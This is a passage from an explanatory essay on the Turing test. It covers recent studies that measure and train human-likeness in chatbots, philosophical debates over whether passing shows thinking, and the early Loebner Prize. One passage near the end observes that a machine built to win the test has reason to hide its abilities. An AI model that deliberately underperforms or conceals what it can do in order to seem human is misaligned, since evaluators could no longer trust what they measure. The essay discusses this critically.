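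The crowdworkers who chatted with Meena knew it was a chatbot, so the test did not reward deception. In a separate check, crowdworkers judged whether replies looked like something a person might say, and these judgments closely followed the average of sensibleness and specificity (R² = 0.96). However, the check covered only a handful of programs in 2020, when the usual sign of a machine was a reply that made no sense. A current assistant would probably make sense and be specific more often than people, yet its users would still recognise it as a machine at once. A person who types "lol same" would lose points for specificity but might still be judged human in a Turing test. The average measures conversational quality, and the human score of 86% is a poor ceiling for that.

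*Spot The Bot* (Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues, 2020) still had people judge whether a speaker was human or machine, but nobody had to talk to the chatbots. The chatbots talked to one another, and the researchers mixed these conversations with ones between people. Crowdworkers read the first two, three or five exchanges of a conversation (fewer for the shorter chats) and marked each speaker as human, bot or unsure. A chatbot beat its partner if it got the more human label.

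They also used survival analysis, a method from medicine for estimating how long patients live after a treatment. Here "death" is the moment a reader spots the bot. If a reader identifies a bot after three exchanges, it became detectable somewhere in those three. If a reader marks it as human or unsure after five, it survived at least five. From many such verdicts, the method estimates the chance that a bot is still undetected at each length, and which faults, such as poor fluency, lead to earlier detection.

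Having people read conversations between bots takes little effort, because nobody has to talk to a bad chatbot. But the readers can't ask questions, and the bots never face awkward ones. Deriu and colleagues also assumed that every bot eventually gives itself away. That assumption was safe in 2020 but no longer is, because interrogators in Jones and Bergen's split-screen games did no better than chance at telling people from two language models given the persona prompt.

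### A classifier as the judge

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) replaced human judges with a classifier in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*. They argue that human readers miss too much to validate simulations in which language models stand in for people. Nine open models imitated particular users of X, Bluesky and Reddit by writing one-sentence replies to posts. The researchers then trained the classifier on labelled human and machine replies and measured its accuracy on replies it had not seen.

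When the models had only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time on every platform. Adding the description had made almost no difference to its accuracy. Ten examples of the user's real replies lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points, and relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. In live tests a persona prompt can double a model's win rate, so the description's small effect is further evidence that human judges and classifiers rely on different things. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a summary of someone's interests is not the same as coaching on how to seem human.

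Contrary to common assumptions, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama was no harder to detect than the 8-billion one, and models given extra training to be helpful assistants were easier to detect than models without it. Emotional tone, including how toxic the replies were, was among the most persistent giveaways.

Pagan and colleagues also had each model write 20 drafts of every reply, and chose among them in two ways. Picking the draft that looked most human to a second classifier lowered the main classifier's accuracy by another 5 to 10 points, though never to 50%. Picking the draft closest in meaning to what the user had written raised the median similarity on Bluesky from 0.36 to 0.51 (1 would be identical), while the most human-looking drafts scored 0.32. They call this a trade-off between sounding human and saying what people say, but the two goals may be unrelated rather than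 opposed, because the two methods picked the same draft 5% to 10% of the time, and picking at random would give 5%. Similarity to one real reply also has the same weakness as BLEU, since a good reply can be quite different from the one somebody gave.

The 85% figure is specific to its set-up. The classifier was trained and tested on output from the same models, most of them small. The human examples were not replies to the same posts as the models' replies, so the classifier may have learned differences in subject as well as style.

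### Tone and behaviour

Two recent measures are about anthropomorphism rather than passing for a person. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, score the tone of a text by asking who would be likely to say it. For a text s, they use the older language model GPT-2 to calculate

HumT(s) = log [ P("He said" + s) + P("She said" + s) ] / P("It said" + s)

HumT gives "Hello!" a positive score, because people say it far more often than things do, and gives a piece of computer code a negative one. Texts by people scored higher than chatbots' answers to the same prompts, which is some evidence that the score measures what it should. But a drug dosage typed out by a person would score low, and a chatbot's opening "Happy to help!" scores high, although many people now take that phrase as a sign of a machine. Cheng and colleagues say that HumT measures only tone, works only in English, and reflects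 the norms of the American English that GPT-2 learned.

The score was applied to more than 400,000 examples, mostly pairs of chatbot answers in which people had marked a favourite. The favourites had a slightly less human tone, except in greetings. The largest gap in any collection was about 4%. The score also rose with signs of social closeness (r = 0.87) and fell with signs of high status (r = −0.80), so "human-like" here means something close to friendly and deferential.

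*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) scores chatbots by counting 14 human-like behaviours, including expressing empathy, claiming feelings or a body, and using "I". One language model plays a user who talks about a friendship or a trip, the chatbot under test answers for five turns, and three other models mark which behaviours occur in each answer. A behaviour counts if at least two of the three mark it, except for "I", which a program counts. The study covered 960 conversations with each of four chatbots. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn, so a test of single replies would miss much of the behaviour users encounter.

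To test whether the count matters to people, 1,101 participants talked for 10 to 20 minutes with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro instructed to show either many of these behaviours or few. On average, participants rated the first version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. This supports the list as a whole, but it does not show that each behaviour matters or that users would notice the much smaller differences between ordinary chatbots.

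A high count would not help a machine pass a Turing test and might well hurt its chances. All four chatbots frequently validated the user's feelings, but a stranger who answers small talk with "I understand how you feel" sounds like an assistant. The persona prompt describes a terse 19-year-old, who would use few of the warm phrases on the list.

### HAL, step by step

Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, try to measure the qualities that distinguish people from machines in a Turing test and then train models to show more of them. They first gave GPT-5 each of the 557 pairs of conversations from the split-screen experiments. They asked it to say which witness was human and to write three to five general statements about what had helped it decide, such as "Responds with personal experiences or emotions."

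This produced 2,735 statements, many of them near-duplicates. A program grouped them by meaning into 53 clusters, and a language model merged those into 32 traits. GPT-5 then read every conversation separately and rated the witness on each trait from 1 (mostly absent) to 5 (conclusively present).

The last step was a logistic regression, a standard method that finds the weights that best separate two groups. With Aᵢ as the rating on trait i, Wᵢ as its weight and b as a constant,

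score = A₁W₁ + A₂W₂ + … + b

and the estimated probability that the witness is human is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). On conversations left out of the fitting, this was right 77.5% of the time. Keeping only the 16 traits with the largest weights lowered that to 77.1%. Some of the 16 are in the next table.

| Trait | Weight |
|---|---|
| Brief and casual replies, no over-explaining | 1.37 |
| Small typos, uneven punctuation | 0.71 |
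| Lower-case texting style | 0.47 |
| Sometimes impatient, ends the chat quickly | 0.26 |
| Casual slang and abbreviations | −0.22 |
| Casual, playful humour | −0.31 |
| Natural follow-up questions | −0.43 |
| Natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 |

Suppose a conversation has a score of 0, meaning the witness is equally likely to be a person or a machine. Raising the "brief and casual" rating by two points, say from 2 to 4, adds 2 × 1.37, or about 2.75, to the score and increases the estimated probability that the witness is human from 50% to 94%. Raising the typos rating by two points would add another 1.4 to the score.

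The weights improve considerably on GPT-5's own judgment. When GPT-5 chose between the two witnesses itself, it was right 65% of the time, although comparing two conversations should be easier than judging one. The weights raised the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, from 40% to 74%. A judge that identifies the right features but draws the wrong conclusion from them is still useful, because the regression can reverse the conclusion.

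The regression gave negative weights to nine of the 16 traits, including humour, slang and follow-up questions, so they count against a witness even though GPT-5 had proposed all of them as signs of a human. Hasan and colleagues explain that the method can give each trait whichever sign best separates the groups. One probable reason for the reversals is that traits such as slang and brevity go together, and a regression may give one overlapping trait a negative weight merely to correct for another. Another is that many of the machines were prompted to use slang, so slang may really have pointed to a machine in these transcripts. In either case, the table describes this set of conversations and is not a guide to how people talk.

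The traits came from the same 557 games that supplied the accuracy figures, so a test on other data matters. Hasan and colleagues tested the score on 146 medical conversations in which a doctor talked either to an actor playing a patient or to GPT-3.5-turbo. The AUC was 0.907, which means that a randomly chosen human conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen machine one about 91% of the time. That is a strong result on a very different subject, though GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model that is easy to spot. The score can rank conversations in a new setting, but it needs a new cut-off there. The average score was −1.66 for the human patients and −4.68 for the machine, and under the original formula a score of −1.66 means only a 16% chance of being human.

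### Training a model on the score

Hasan and colleagues then used the score as a training target. They wrote 1,800 patient descriptions and had a mixture of eight language models write seven doctor–patient dialogues for each. GPT-5 scored the dialogues, and the researchers kept 7,175 pairs with clearly different scores. They trained seven open models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, with direct preference optimization, a method that makes a model more likely to write the preferred text of each pair and less likely to write the other. The score rose for every model.

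Eight language models wrote all of these dialogues. LLaMa-3.1-405B's had the highest average score (−2.69) and GPT-4.1's the lowest (−5.38), so the preferred text in a pair must often have been LLaMa's. The models trained on these pairs therefore learned, to some extent, to write like LLaMa.

For the human comparison, 69 online participants played a doctor, chatted with two chatbots side by side, and said which seemed more human. Across 326 comparisons, the trained version of Qwen2.5-14B had a win rate of 61.8%, the untrained version 53.6% and GPT-4o-mini 34.3%. These rates pool comparisons against different opponents, and GPT-4o-mini lost to both versions of Qwen. The totals imply that about 108 comparisons were between the two versions of Qwen, and their reported ratings imply that the trained one would win about 55% of those, with a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 64%. The improvement could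 therefore be due to chance, though Hasan and colleagues call it clear. Participants never compared the chatbots with a person, so the experiment can't show how close the trained model came to seeming human.

Whatever its size, the gain came with a loss of diversity. Training changed the Qwen model most on "brief and casual", the trait with the largest weight. The model's ratings also bunched together on that trait and on three others: asking follow-up questions, steering the conversation, and giving direct personal details. Real people vary in all of these. A doctor might find the trained model's short answers natural in one conversation, but would get the same short answers in every later one. HUSE was built to detect this loss, but HAL's score cannot, because it rates one conversation at a time.

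The highest possible score would go to a speaker who types briefly and carelessly in lower case, gets impatient, never jokes and never asks anything back. Few people talk like that, and it would be a poor way for a simulated patient to talk. The human witnesses wrote short, untidy messages because they were strangers typing quickly in a timed game, and a model can copy that style without being in the same situation. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that works well as an indicator stops working once people aim at it.

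Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 500 pairs of answers in which people had preferred the one with the lower HumT score, and the model's tone became less human. Annotators chose the retrained model's answers 40% of the time and the original's 36%, which is not a significant difference. The retrained model did better on a standard benchmark that tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers. But in one of the benchmark's sets of maths problems, the word "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones, so a model that had merely learned to avoid "I" would score higher without being better at maths.

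Hasan and colleagues tested for side effects with two emotional intelligence benchmarks, and the results were mostly stable. These results are reassuring about emotional reasoning, but they don't show whether the trained models give shorter and less complete answers to medical or technical questions.

A developer could slow the decay by collecting new conversations with the trained model as a witness and refitting the weights. Li, Monroe and colleagues built this into their training in 2017, updating the discriminator five times for each generator update so that it kept learning the generator's latest habits. HAL's judge stays fixed, but people can read its 16 traits. Someone who checks them after training can see that brevity has come to dominate, which is much harder to detect in a discriminator.

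## Does passing show that a machine thinks?

A developer can raise a chatbot's human-likeness score without caring whether the chatbot thinks. Turing did care. He proposed his game as a substitute for the question "Can machines think?", and his case for the substitution comes to roughly this:

1. People credit one another with thought on the evidence of behaviour.
2. An open conversation can probe almost any human ability.
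3. A machine that an interrogator cannot tell from a person gives the interrogator the same evidence as a person does.
4. So people should credit that machine with thought too.

Turing defended the idea that people judge other minds by behaviour in his reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* (Proudfoot, 2020) quotes a 1949 lecture in which Jefferson refused to agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing answered in his 1950 paper that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. In practice, people avoid this difficulty by assuming that everyone thinks. Turing accepted that there was a mystery about consciousness,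 but he doubted that anyone had to solve it before answering his question.

The idea that conversation can probe almost anything is much older than computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* discusses the seventeenth-century philosopher René Descartes, who was confident that no machine could think. He also held that no machine could give a sensible answer to whatever anyone said to it. If giving such answers requires thought, a machine that did so would be evidence that he was wrong about machines being unable to think.

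### A definition, a guarantee or evidence

Philosophers disagree about how strong a conclusion Turing wanted. On the strongest reading, he defined thinking as the ability to pass the test. The psychologist Robert French, in *The Turing Test*, a review of the first fifty years of debate, credits him with an elegant "operational definition of thinking", which is one that equates a thing with the procedure for measuring it. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), points out that if "thinking" just means passing, it makes no sense to ask whether a machine that passed really thinks, or whether a machine that failed did so for some irrelevant reason.

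Block repeats this reading in a later chapter, but Turing's own words count against it. Proudfoot's *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes the 1952 broadcast, in which Turing said he did not want to define thinking. If pressed, he could say only that it was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head".

On a weaker reading, passing guarantees that a machine thinks, but a machine that fails may think too. Turing accepted in 1950 that a machine might think in a way very different from a person's and so do badly at the game. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) explains the appeal of this reading by comparing a cold with fluency in Italian. A child can fake a cold by producing the symptoms without their hidden cause. Nobody can fake an hour of perfect Italian, because speaking it that well is all there is to being fluent. People accept or reject the guarantee depending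 on whether they think intelligence is like fluency or like a cold.

On the third reading, passing is good evidence that a machine thinks, but later evidence can overturn it. The philosopher James Moor proposed this in 1976. He argued that he believes other people think because thinking is part of the theory that explains their behaviour, and that he could learn about a computer's thinking in the same way. Douglas Stalker replied in 1978 that the computational procedure a computer follows explains its behaviour better. Moor answered that thinking explained the behaviour at least as well. The two explanations may not compete, since a person's thinking presumably also has some mechanism behind it.

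Passing is stronger evidence of thinking when an unthinking machine is less likely to pass. Suppose a thinking machine would pass half the time and an unthinking one only one time in 100. A pass then multiplies the odds that the machine thinks by 50. If an unthinking machine with a well-chosen persona prompt could pass one time in four, a pass only doubles the odds. Failing is weak evidence against thinking in both cases, since it cuts the odds by about half in the first and by a third in the second.

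One imaginable machine that passes without thinking is enough to refute the claim that passing defines or guarantees thinking. But to weaken Moor's claim, a critic has to show that such machines are likely in practice.

### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known objection in 1980. He imagined himself in a room with boxes of Chinese characters, a language he could not read, and a rulebook in English. People outside send in questions in Chinese. Searle uses the rulebook to match the shapes and sends out other characters, which are excellent answers. The people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but Searle does not understand a word. He argued that a computer likewise follows rules about the shapes of symbols, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

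The usual answer, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one component. The whole system, including the rulebook and the characters, may understand Chinese although he does not, much as a brain understands a sentence although no single nerve cell does. Searle responded that if he memorised the rulebook and did all the work in his head, he would contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of this reply say that his head might then hold a second mind whose knowledge he does not share.

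At this point, each side relies on an intuition the other rejects. Shieber imagines an Italian room whose replies are fluent, often funny and always insightful, and thinks most people would find it silly to say the room was faking. He calls Searle's central claim, that a system that only manipulates symbols could not be intelligent, "an article of faith".

According to Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things*, the way language models achieve their fluency "fatally undermines" Searle's argument, although his conclusion might still be true. Unlike the rulebook most readers picture, a language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, and words with related meanings get similar lists, so its calculations depend on more than the shapes of the symbols. But Searle could also do those calculations by hand without learning what any of the words mean.

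If the man in Searle's Chinese room ran LLaMa-3.1-405B by hand, at one multiplication per second, he would need about 13,000 years to produce one word or part of a word. The model has about 405 billion weights, and each word or part of a word takes roughly one multiplication per weight. This makes the thought experiment less persuasive, because a man who spends his whole life on a small fraction of one word couldn't report whether the system understands Chinese. But it doesn't refute Searle, who could say that speed makes no difference to whether a process involves understanding.

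The recent passes don't affect this dispute, because Searle granted from the start that the room's answers were as good as a native speaker's.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, also deny that good answers are enough, but for a different reason. They argue that a model's words have literal meaning only if the model has certain kinds of intention, and that it cannot plausibly have them. If so, a model could pass a Turing test with words that have no literal meaning. One response is that English words already have meanings, whoever or whatever produces them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject a related response, which relies on deference to other speakers. Even meaningful outputs would not show that the model thinks, since a printed phrasebook contains meaningful sentences and has no thoughts.

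### A machine that looks up every reply

Block describes a machine whose workings are so simple that hardly anyone would say it thinks, so his objection does not depend on a disputed intuition about understanding. He first removes the human judge, who may be gullible, as ELIZA's users were, or so prejudiced as to reject an intelligent machine for its "machinish" style. He supposes instead that somebody can define what counts as a sensible reply. On the view he wants to refute, intelligence is then the capacity to reply sensibly to anything a questioner might type.

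Block imagines programmers who write down every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which at least one side's remarks make sense. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on. The machine can always reply sensibly, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of everything it types.

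Block compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man looks like a genius but is only passing on the grandmasters' moves. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it, so no purely behavioural test can guarantee intelligence.

He does not think this applies to every machine. If engineers gave a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, he says, its intelligence would be its own, just as a person's intelligence is their own even if it results from their parents' skilful efforts.

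*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine is enough to show that it lacks intelligence, and that Block therefore has not shown that anyone needs to look inside it. Most of the discussion has instead concerned the machine's size.

Block did the first calculation himself. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Block supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's test contains 100 sentences. The number of possible conversations is then

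(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. A more economical version stores a tree, with one reply to each thing that the interrogator might say at each point. Only the interrogator's 50 sentences then multiply the possibilities, but that still makes 10⁷⁵⁰ of them.

These numbers did not worry Block because he was refuting a claim about the concept of intelligence, and for that the machine only has to be logically possible. He added that if matter in some part of the universe were infinitely divisible, the whole store might fit into a space the size of a head.

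Shieber accepts that Block is logically right. He argues that the test still works if passing only has to show intelligence with a tiny chance of error, and only for machines that could exist. To support this, he infers a general capacity from a sample of conversations and rules out a machine that uses a lookup table.

To explain sampling, he imagines a black dartboard with a red region of unknown size. If 75 of 100 randomly thrown darts land in the red, the region almost certainly covers more than half the board. Likewise, an interrogator can draw k lines of questioning at random from all possible ones. If the machine could reply sensibly to fewer than half of all of them, the chance that it would still manage more than 75% of the sample is less than

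e^(−k/16)

which is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A machine that had merely memorised some conversations would therefore need to have memorised at least about half of all possible ones.

The storage calculation uses an estimate that English carries about one bit of information per character, so that there are about 2ⁿ likely texts of n characters. A table with an entry for each one needs at least 2ⁿ bits. If S is the storage available, the longest text that the table can cover is

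n = log₂ S

Shieber estimated S for the whole universe. Physicists think nothing can store information at scales below about 10⁻³⁵ metres, which allows 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could affect any given place has a volume of at most 10⁷⁹ cubic metres. That makes 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounded up to 10²⁰⁰. The next table converts this and other figures into lengths of text, using his five characters per word and 200 spoken words per minute.

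| Storage available to the table | Bits | Longest text it can cover | Speaking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as LLaMa-3.1-405B's weights | 6.5 × 10¹² | 43 characters, 9 words | 3 seconds |
| The universe, by a stricter physical limit | 10¹²⁰ | 399 characters, 80 words | 24 seconds |
| The universe, by Shieber's generous estimate | 10²⁰⁰ | 664 characters, 133 words | 40 seconds |
| 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times the generous estimate | 10¹²⁰⁰ | 3,986 characters, 797 words | 4 minutes |

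The stricter limit comes from work on gravity and quantum theory. It holds however finely matter divides, so Shieber uses it against Block's suggestion about infinitely divisible matter. Even a huge error in the estimate barely changes the length of conversation the table could cover, because each extra character doubles the table. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), a later blog post by Shieber, introduces another of his papers, which, judging by its title, argues that no memorising machine can pass a Turing test.

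Typed chats are shorter than Shieber's spoken ones. In Jones and Bergen's median five-minute game, the interrogator sent each witness about four messages. If each had 40 characters, the table would need about 2¹⁶⁰ entries, or 10⁴⁸. That would fit in the universe, although it is about one entry for every 90 atoms in the Earth. A fifteen-minute game with 11 such messages would need 10¹³² entries, which exceeds the stricter limit. The five-minute games are therefore too short for Shieber's argument in its strict form, but nobody could build a table even for them.

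LLaMa, which interrogators could not tell from a person, is not Block's machine. Showing this doesn't require an argument about the size of the universe, because anyone can download the model and see how big it is. Its 405 billion weights, at 16 bits each, come to 6.5 × 10¹² bits, and a table of that size would run out after about nine words from the interrogator.

Block foresaw a more realistic machine that combines a small number of stored conversations with some of ELIZA's tricks. It could pass because people get bored, misread questions and ramble, and it only has to match them. Such a machine would fail Shieber's test if the questions were random. But real interrogators choose questions that people usually ask strangers, and Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk, which covers only a small part of possible conversation. Their games are good evidence that the models can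 handle small talk, but much weaker evidence that they can converse in general.

Block also argued that anyone who limits the machine's storage has already conceded his point, since storage is a fact about its inner workings. Shieber agrees that the condition concerns inner workings, but holds that a test of behaviour can reveal whether a machine meets it. His reply defeats only Block's objection, as he says. A compact machine could still lack intelligence for some other reason.

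Shieber's argument matters for people who read transcripts because, unlike an interrogator who chose the questions, they do not know whether the questions were arranged in advance. A transcript would look the same if the interrogator had kept to subjects that the machine could handle, as in a rehearsed demonstration.

### Questions that only a human should answer well

French (1990) raised a different objection. He agreed with Turing that whatever passes must be intelligent, but thought that only something that had lived a human life could pass. *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* describes two philosophers on a Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Unable to define flight, they decide that a machine certainly flies if nobody watching on radar can tell it from a seagull. Aeroplanes, helicopters and bats all fail. The test detects only seagull-like flight,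 and French thought that Turing's test similarly detects only human-like thinking.

French supported this with what he called subcognitive questions, which depend on associations that people pick up without noticing. The interrogator might ask the witnesses to rate, from 0 to 10, how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. Most people would dislike the cereal's name because it sounds like "ugh" and "blob", and would find the bear's name sweet because it sounds like "snugly". French also suggested questions that use ordinary words, such as how good dry leaves are as hiding places or pens are as weapons. The interrogator would ask a group of people 50 to 100 such questions before the test, then pick as the human the witness whose answers were closer to the group's averages.

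He rejected the suggestion that such questions are unfair and that interrogators should leave them out. He argued that any broad conversation contains some, because analogies, jokes and poetry rely on the same associations. These associations also depend on the body. A being just like us but with eyes on its knees would have different associations with bicycles, long trousers and crowded hallways, and an interrogator could discover this through text alone.

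French thought a programmer would have to either enter all these associations by hand, which he considered hopeless, or give the machine human experience. In 2001 the computer scientist Peter Turney instead used a program that searched 350 million web pages for words that tend to occur together and used the counts to answer some of French's questions. *Why Co-occurrence Information Alone Is Not Sufficient to Answer Subcognitive Questions*, a reply to Turney, reports that the same program failed on even simple questions of this kind. It attributes the failure to the program's inability to take account of how words are related and in what context.

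Language models have greatly strengthened Turney's case. They also learn from which words occur together, but they take account of context, and their training text contains a huge record of what people associate with dry leaves and teddy bears. Questions about human experience helped Jones and Bergen's interrogators little, and the few questions about the senses did not help the Finnish judges at all. A machine can evidently talk convincingly about an experience for a few minutes without having had it.

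None of these interrogators followed French's procedure of polling people beforehand and then asking witnesses for dozens of ratings, so they have not fully tested his prediction. But his scoring rule might now favour the machine. Any one person's ratings differ from the average, whereas a model that has learned from millions of people may give ratings close to the average. If individuals typically differed from the average by two points on each question and the model by one, the interrogator would nearly always pick the model as the human. A better rule would check whether a witness's ratings differ from the average by about as much as real people's do.

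French's 1990 position was that passing the Turing test guarantees intelligence. If he was right, either the models that recently passed are intelligent, or they have not passed the test he had in mind because nobody asked them enough subcognitive questions. The second explanation is easier to defend for a chat in which the witness writes four short messages.

### Harnad and the missing body

Stevan Harnad thinks that conversation covers too little of what people can do. In *The Turing Test at 75 (with ChatGPT)* (2025), a published exchange with ChatGPT, he distinguishes three levels. A machine reaches T2 if nobody can tell its verbal abilities from a person's. To reach T3, it must also match what people do with their senses and bodies, and how these abilities connect with their words, so it must be a robot. To reach T4, it must also match the observable workings of the brain.

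Harnad's standard for T2 is also demanding. He says that complete indistinguishability over a lifetime, far longer than fifteen minutes, is "close enough" for deciding whether others have minds. He also thinks that no level would explain why thinking is accompanied by feeling, and that Turing knew this. A machine at T4 would have all the observable features that go with consciousness, but scientists would still not know what causes consciousness.

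According to Temtsin and colleagues, the Loebner Prize organisers raised the requirement for the grand prize from the ordinary Turing test to a version of Harnad's robotic one, after some chatbots made progress without showing any actual capacity for thought. The philosopher Paul Schweizer has proposed an even harder test, in which the machine must also develop its abilities by itself.

French replies to Harnad in *Peeking Behind the Screen* that the harder versions are unnecessary, because an interrogator who asks the right questions can already detect a missing body through text. Language models weaken that reply. If a model can learn from text alone what people say about falling off a bicycle, its answers don't reveal whether it has a body, and the interrogator would need to watch it try to ride a bicycle. The passes therefore strengthen Harnad's case for T3, at least for anyone who thinks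 bodily abilities are part of intelligence. Someone who thinks paralysis doesn't reduce a person's intelligence may not see why a machine should need those abilities.

### Thinking as something observers see

Diane Proudfoot thinks most of this debate misreads Turing. She points out that the game records an interrogator's response, not a machine's behaviour. Someone who wanted to measure behaviour would have no reason to include deception or a human competitor, and could set the machine a series of tasks. In his 1948 report, Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept". He wrote that whether people see a thing as intelligent depends on their own "state of mind and training" no less than on what the thing is like. People who can explain and predict its behaviour, he wrote, have little temptation to see it as intelligent.

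Proudfoot compares this to a common theory of colour, on which a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. In her version, a computer thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted imitation game.

The clause "in the actual world" is meant to exclude Block's machine, which could not exist. Proudfoot finds support for the clause in the 1952 broadcast. In it, Max Newman said that a programmer could take about an hour to write a routine that finds the best move in chess by analysing every possible game, but that the routine would take thousands of millions of years to give an answer. Turing agreed that time was the real technical difficulty.

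She also rejects Moor's reading. Newman said in the broadcast that the jury may not "go behind the scenes" to criticise the machine's method, and Turing agreed. If thinking depends partly on observers, there is also no hidden fact inside the machine that a pass could be evidence of. Moor could accept this as an account of Turing's view and still be right about what a pass shows.

On Proudfoot's reading, the interrogator's biases are a serious problem, because people readily see minds in simple things. Her solution is the three-party test. An interrogator who tends to see a mind in any witness will see one in both the human and the machine, and must choose between them on other grounds. The test controls for this tendency, but not for false beliefs about machines, such as the idea that no AI would be rude.

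If her account is right, the recent results seem to imply that GPT-4.5 thinks, since average interrogators chose it over real people as the human. She could reply that the games lasted only five minutes and that no man-woman game provided Turing's benchmark. She could also reply that seeming human is different from seeming intelligent, since some interrogators took ignorance for a sign of a person. But the second reply is hard for her to make, because she describes an interrogator who is taken in as imagining that the machine is an intelligent human being.

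Another difficulty is that the verdict could change while the machine stays the same. If interrogators learned to recognise the persona, GPT-4.5 would start losing and, on this account, would no longer meet the condition for thinking. Depending on observers is less of a problem for colour, because normal eyesight does not change from year to year.

### What the recent passes change

Researchers do not agree that any machine has passed. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, disputes the philosopher Restrepo Echavarría's claims that ChatGPT-4 fails and that nobody had run a minimally serious test. He distinguishes an absolute criterion, a 50% identification rate in the three-party game, from comparisons with how people score. He says GPT-4.5 would be the first machine to meet the absolute criterion if others confirm the result. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes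 people who think language models have passed and therefore show signs of intelligence, people who think they have passed without being intelligent, and people who deny they have passed.

Jones and Bergen accept that the models passed, but suggest that the test now measures human-likeness, and intelligence only indirectly. In 1950, lack of intelligence was probably the main thing that would give a machine away, whereas a machine today may have to hide what it knows. In *Science* in 2024, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warned against treating fluent language as proof of general intelligence, since people once thought that playing chess well required general intelligence, until computers did it without any.

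Jones and Bergen's data support their view, since the persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. The same trained model played in both conditions, so its ability to reason cannot explain the difference. A thinking machine can fail the test, so the lower win rate without the persona doesn't disprove that a pass guarantees thinking. But that guarantee requires that no unthinking machine could have won with the persona, and a few lines about slang and short answers made a large difference to the result.

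Jones and Bergen argue that the models cannot have passed by "cheap tricks" alone, because in a three-party test the machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. This argument is not fully convincing, since an interrogator who judges by style will choose the witness with the more human style, even if the other is much more intelligent. Keeping up the persona does take skill, as GPT-4.5's lead over LLaMa suggests, but that skill could still fall well short of what people mean by thinking.

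They see the test as a useful complement to ordinary benchmarks, whose fixed questions may have appeared in a model's training data. An interrogator can follow up a weak answer or change the subject. But interrogators seldom asked about knowledge or reasoning. Turing's premise that conversation can probe almost any human ability may well be true, but it supports his conclusion only if interrogators use conversation to probe those abilities.

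The undergraduates asked more logic and maths questions than the online participants did, and this was one of the strategies on which they had the largest advantage in accuracy. Jones and Bergen do not report why the questions helped. The models may have reasoned badly, or they may have answered too quickly or too well for a student. If a model was identified because it was too good at maths, it failed the test by showing a sign of intelligence.

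## Is imitating people a good goal for AI?

If a machine can lose a Turing test by being good at maths, anyone who builds a machine to win has a reason to make it hide its abilities. This matters little when researchers run the test occasionally to see how well chatbots are doing, but much more when people treat passing as the aim of their work. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest held from 1991 to 2019, rewarded people for pursuing that aim.

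### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, founded the contest, which was first held at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. The philosopher Daniel Dennett headed the prize committee, whose members included Joseph Weizenbaum, the author of ELIZA. Shieber (1994), who was a referee that day, describes the event in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*.

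The committee knew that no program of the time could pass Turing's test, so it made the test easier. Each contestant, human or machine, had a single topic, and the judges had to keep to it and talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". The ten judges were members of the public with no special knowledge of computer science. Each ranked the contestants from least to most human, then drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people. The ranking decided the prize, so there was always a winner, however bad the programs were.

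Equipment failures reduced the human contestants from four to two, and the committee cut each conversation from about 15 minutes to about seven. On average, the judges ranked both people above all six programs. Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation", won the $1,500 prize for best program. Five of the ten judges judged it human, a larger share than judged Eugene Goostman human in 2014. Three judges took a woman who talked about Shakespeare for a computer, at least one because she knew too much about Shakespeare.

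Weintraub's program used much the same tricks as ELIZA. When a judge wrote that they couldn't say they understood the question, the program asked how they knew they couldn't say they understood it. Such replies normally expose a program, but judges can take them for whimsy when the conversation is meant to be whimsical. Shieber calls this "PARRY's finesse", after the program that simulated paranoia, which made its odd answers seem plausible. He thought Weintraub had found a loophole and deserved to win.

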